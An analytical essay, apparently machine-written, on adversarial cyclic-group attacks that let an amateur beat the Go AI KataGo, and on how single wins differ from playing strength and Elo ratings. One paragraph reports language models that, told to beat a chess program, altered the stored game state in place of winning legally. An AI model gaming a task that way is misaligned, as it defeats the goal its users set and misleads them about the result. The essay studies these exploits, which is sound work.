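A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* called its framing misleading, and the author answered, "You win games of chess, or go, by knowing things your opponent doesn't." The commenter then raised the case of a simulated Carlsen, writing, "Clearly there's some level of engine skill where it's no longer you playing". The wider objection is that KataGo did not change while the other side searched for a single blind spot, and that finding one is different from playing better Go.

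Players also search for weaknesses in human opponents. If a human champion understood a certain kind of position poorly, opponents would aim for it, and the champion would have to fix the weakness or keep losing. The losses would still count, even if they all came from the same weakness.

The comparison leaves out the champion's chance to respond. A second commenter suggested that if Carlsen kept playing an opening with a known refutation, he probably had an answer and was saving it for a game that mattered. KataGo's network has no such answer in reserve. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games would therefore be a poor guide to how he would do in a series against a player who learned between rounds, though this does not diminish the first win.

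KataGo was just as fixed during the years when nobody is known to have beaten it this way. Players on Go servers can face the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it, and Wang and colleagues observe that people can already attack such bots "in a sense". KataGo's code and weights are public, so these players could in principle have looked inside the network, which the adversary could not do. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet as far as the team knows, nobody exploited either of its weaknesses before 2022. Most of them were using it to learn Go rather than looking for unusual ways to beat it, so this doesn't prove that the weakness was hard to find. But if a fixed network were enough to explain the defeats, there should have been more of them before 2022.

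Even after KataGo learned further, newly trained adversaries captured rings again. An opponent that learned during a series would be harder to beat repeatedly, but fixed weights alone do not explain KataGo's difficulty with rings.

A fairer version of the objection is that no human has faced the same treatment. Nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of a professional and check what the professional would play in any position, as the adversary did with KataGo. Such a search might uncover a trick that lets a novice beat a champion. It seems unlikely that the champion would leave a huge group to die when one obvious move would save it, but nobody has been able to run the experiment. The cyclic wins therefore show that people have found an easy, repeatable way to beat KataGo and have not found one against the best humans, but they don't establish that the best humans are less vulnerable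 to this kind of attack.

All of this exploitation used legal moves. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour by AI systems, reported that it had asked language models to beat a strong chess program, and that some of them altered the stored state of the game instead of winning through legal moves. A chess player reviewing those games would find no mistake by the program that explained its lost position. In the cyclic games, Pelrine could point to the turn on which KataGo should have saved its ring, and anyone can set up the position and check.

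### Winning a game and being the stronger player

A player's strength is a prediction about its results in many games against many opponents, which is different from the result of a single game. When results are transitive, people can ignore the difference because the stronger player usually wins. The difference matters for the cyclic attack because the attacker can beat KataGo without being the stronger player.

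Suppose a rating system knew nothing about Pelrine except his 15 games against the KGS bot. It would put him

400 × log₁₀(14/1) ≈ 458

An Elo rating based only on the amateur's games against the KataGo bot would place him above it. That rating would be a reasonable forecast of his next game against the same bot using the same plan, but it would be badly wrong about his games against professionals, because his winning method would not work on them. His 6-dan amateur rating is a much better guide to those games, even though it would never have predicted that he could beat the bot.

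KataGo's rating comes from games against opponents who play normally. It doesn't measure how well KataGo handles cyclic-group attacks, so a high rating doesn't excuse the losses. The losses also don't show that the rating was too high for ordinary play, since KataGo's results against other players didn't change when Pelrine beat it.

The same distinction applies when people use KataGo to study their games. In most positions, its judgment is still far better than Pelrine's, and winning the match gives him no good reason to overrule it. But in a position with a large surrounded ring of stones, a player with a few months' experience may give better advice than KataGo.
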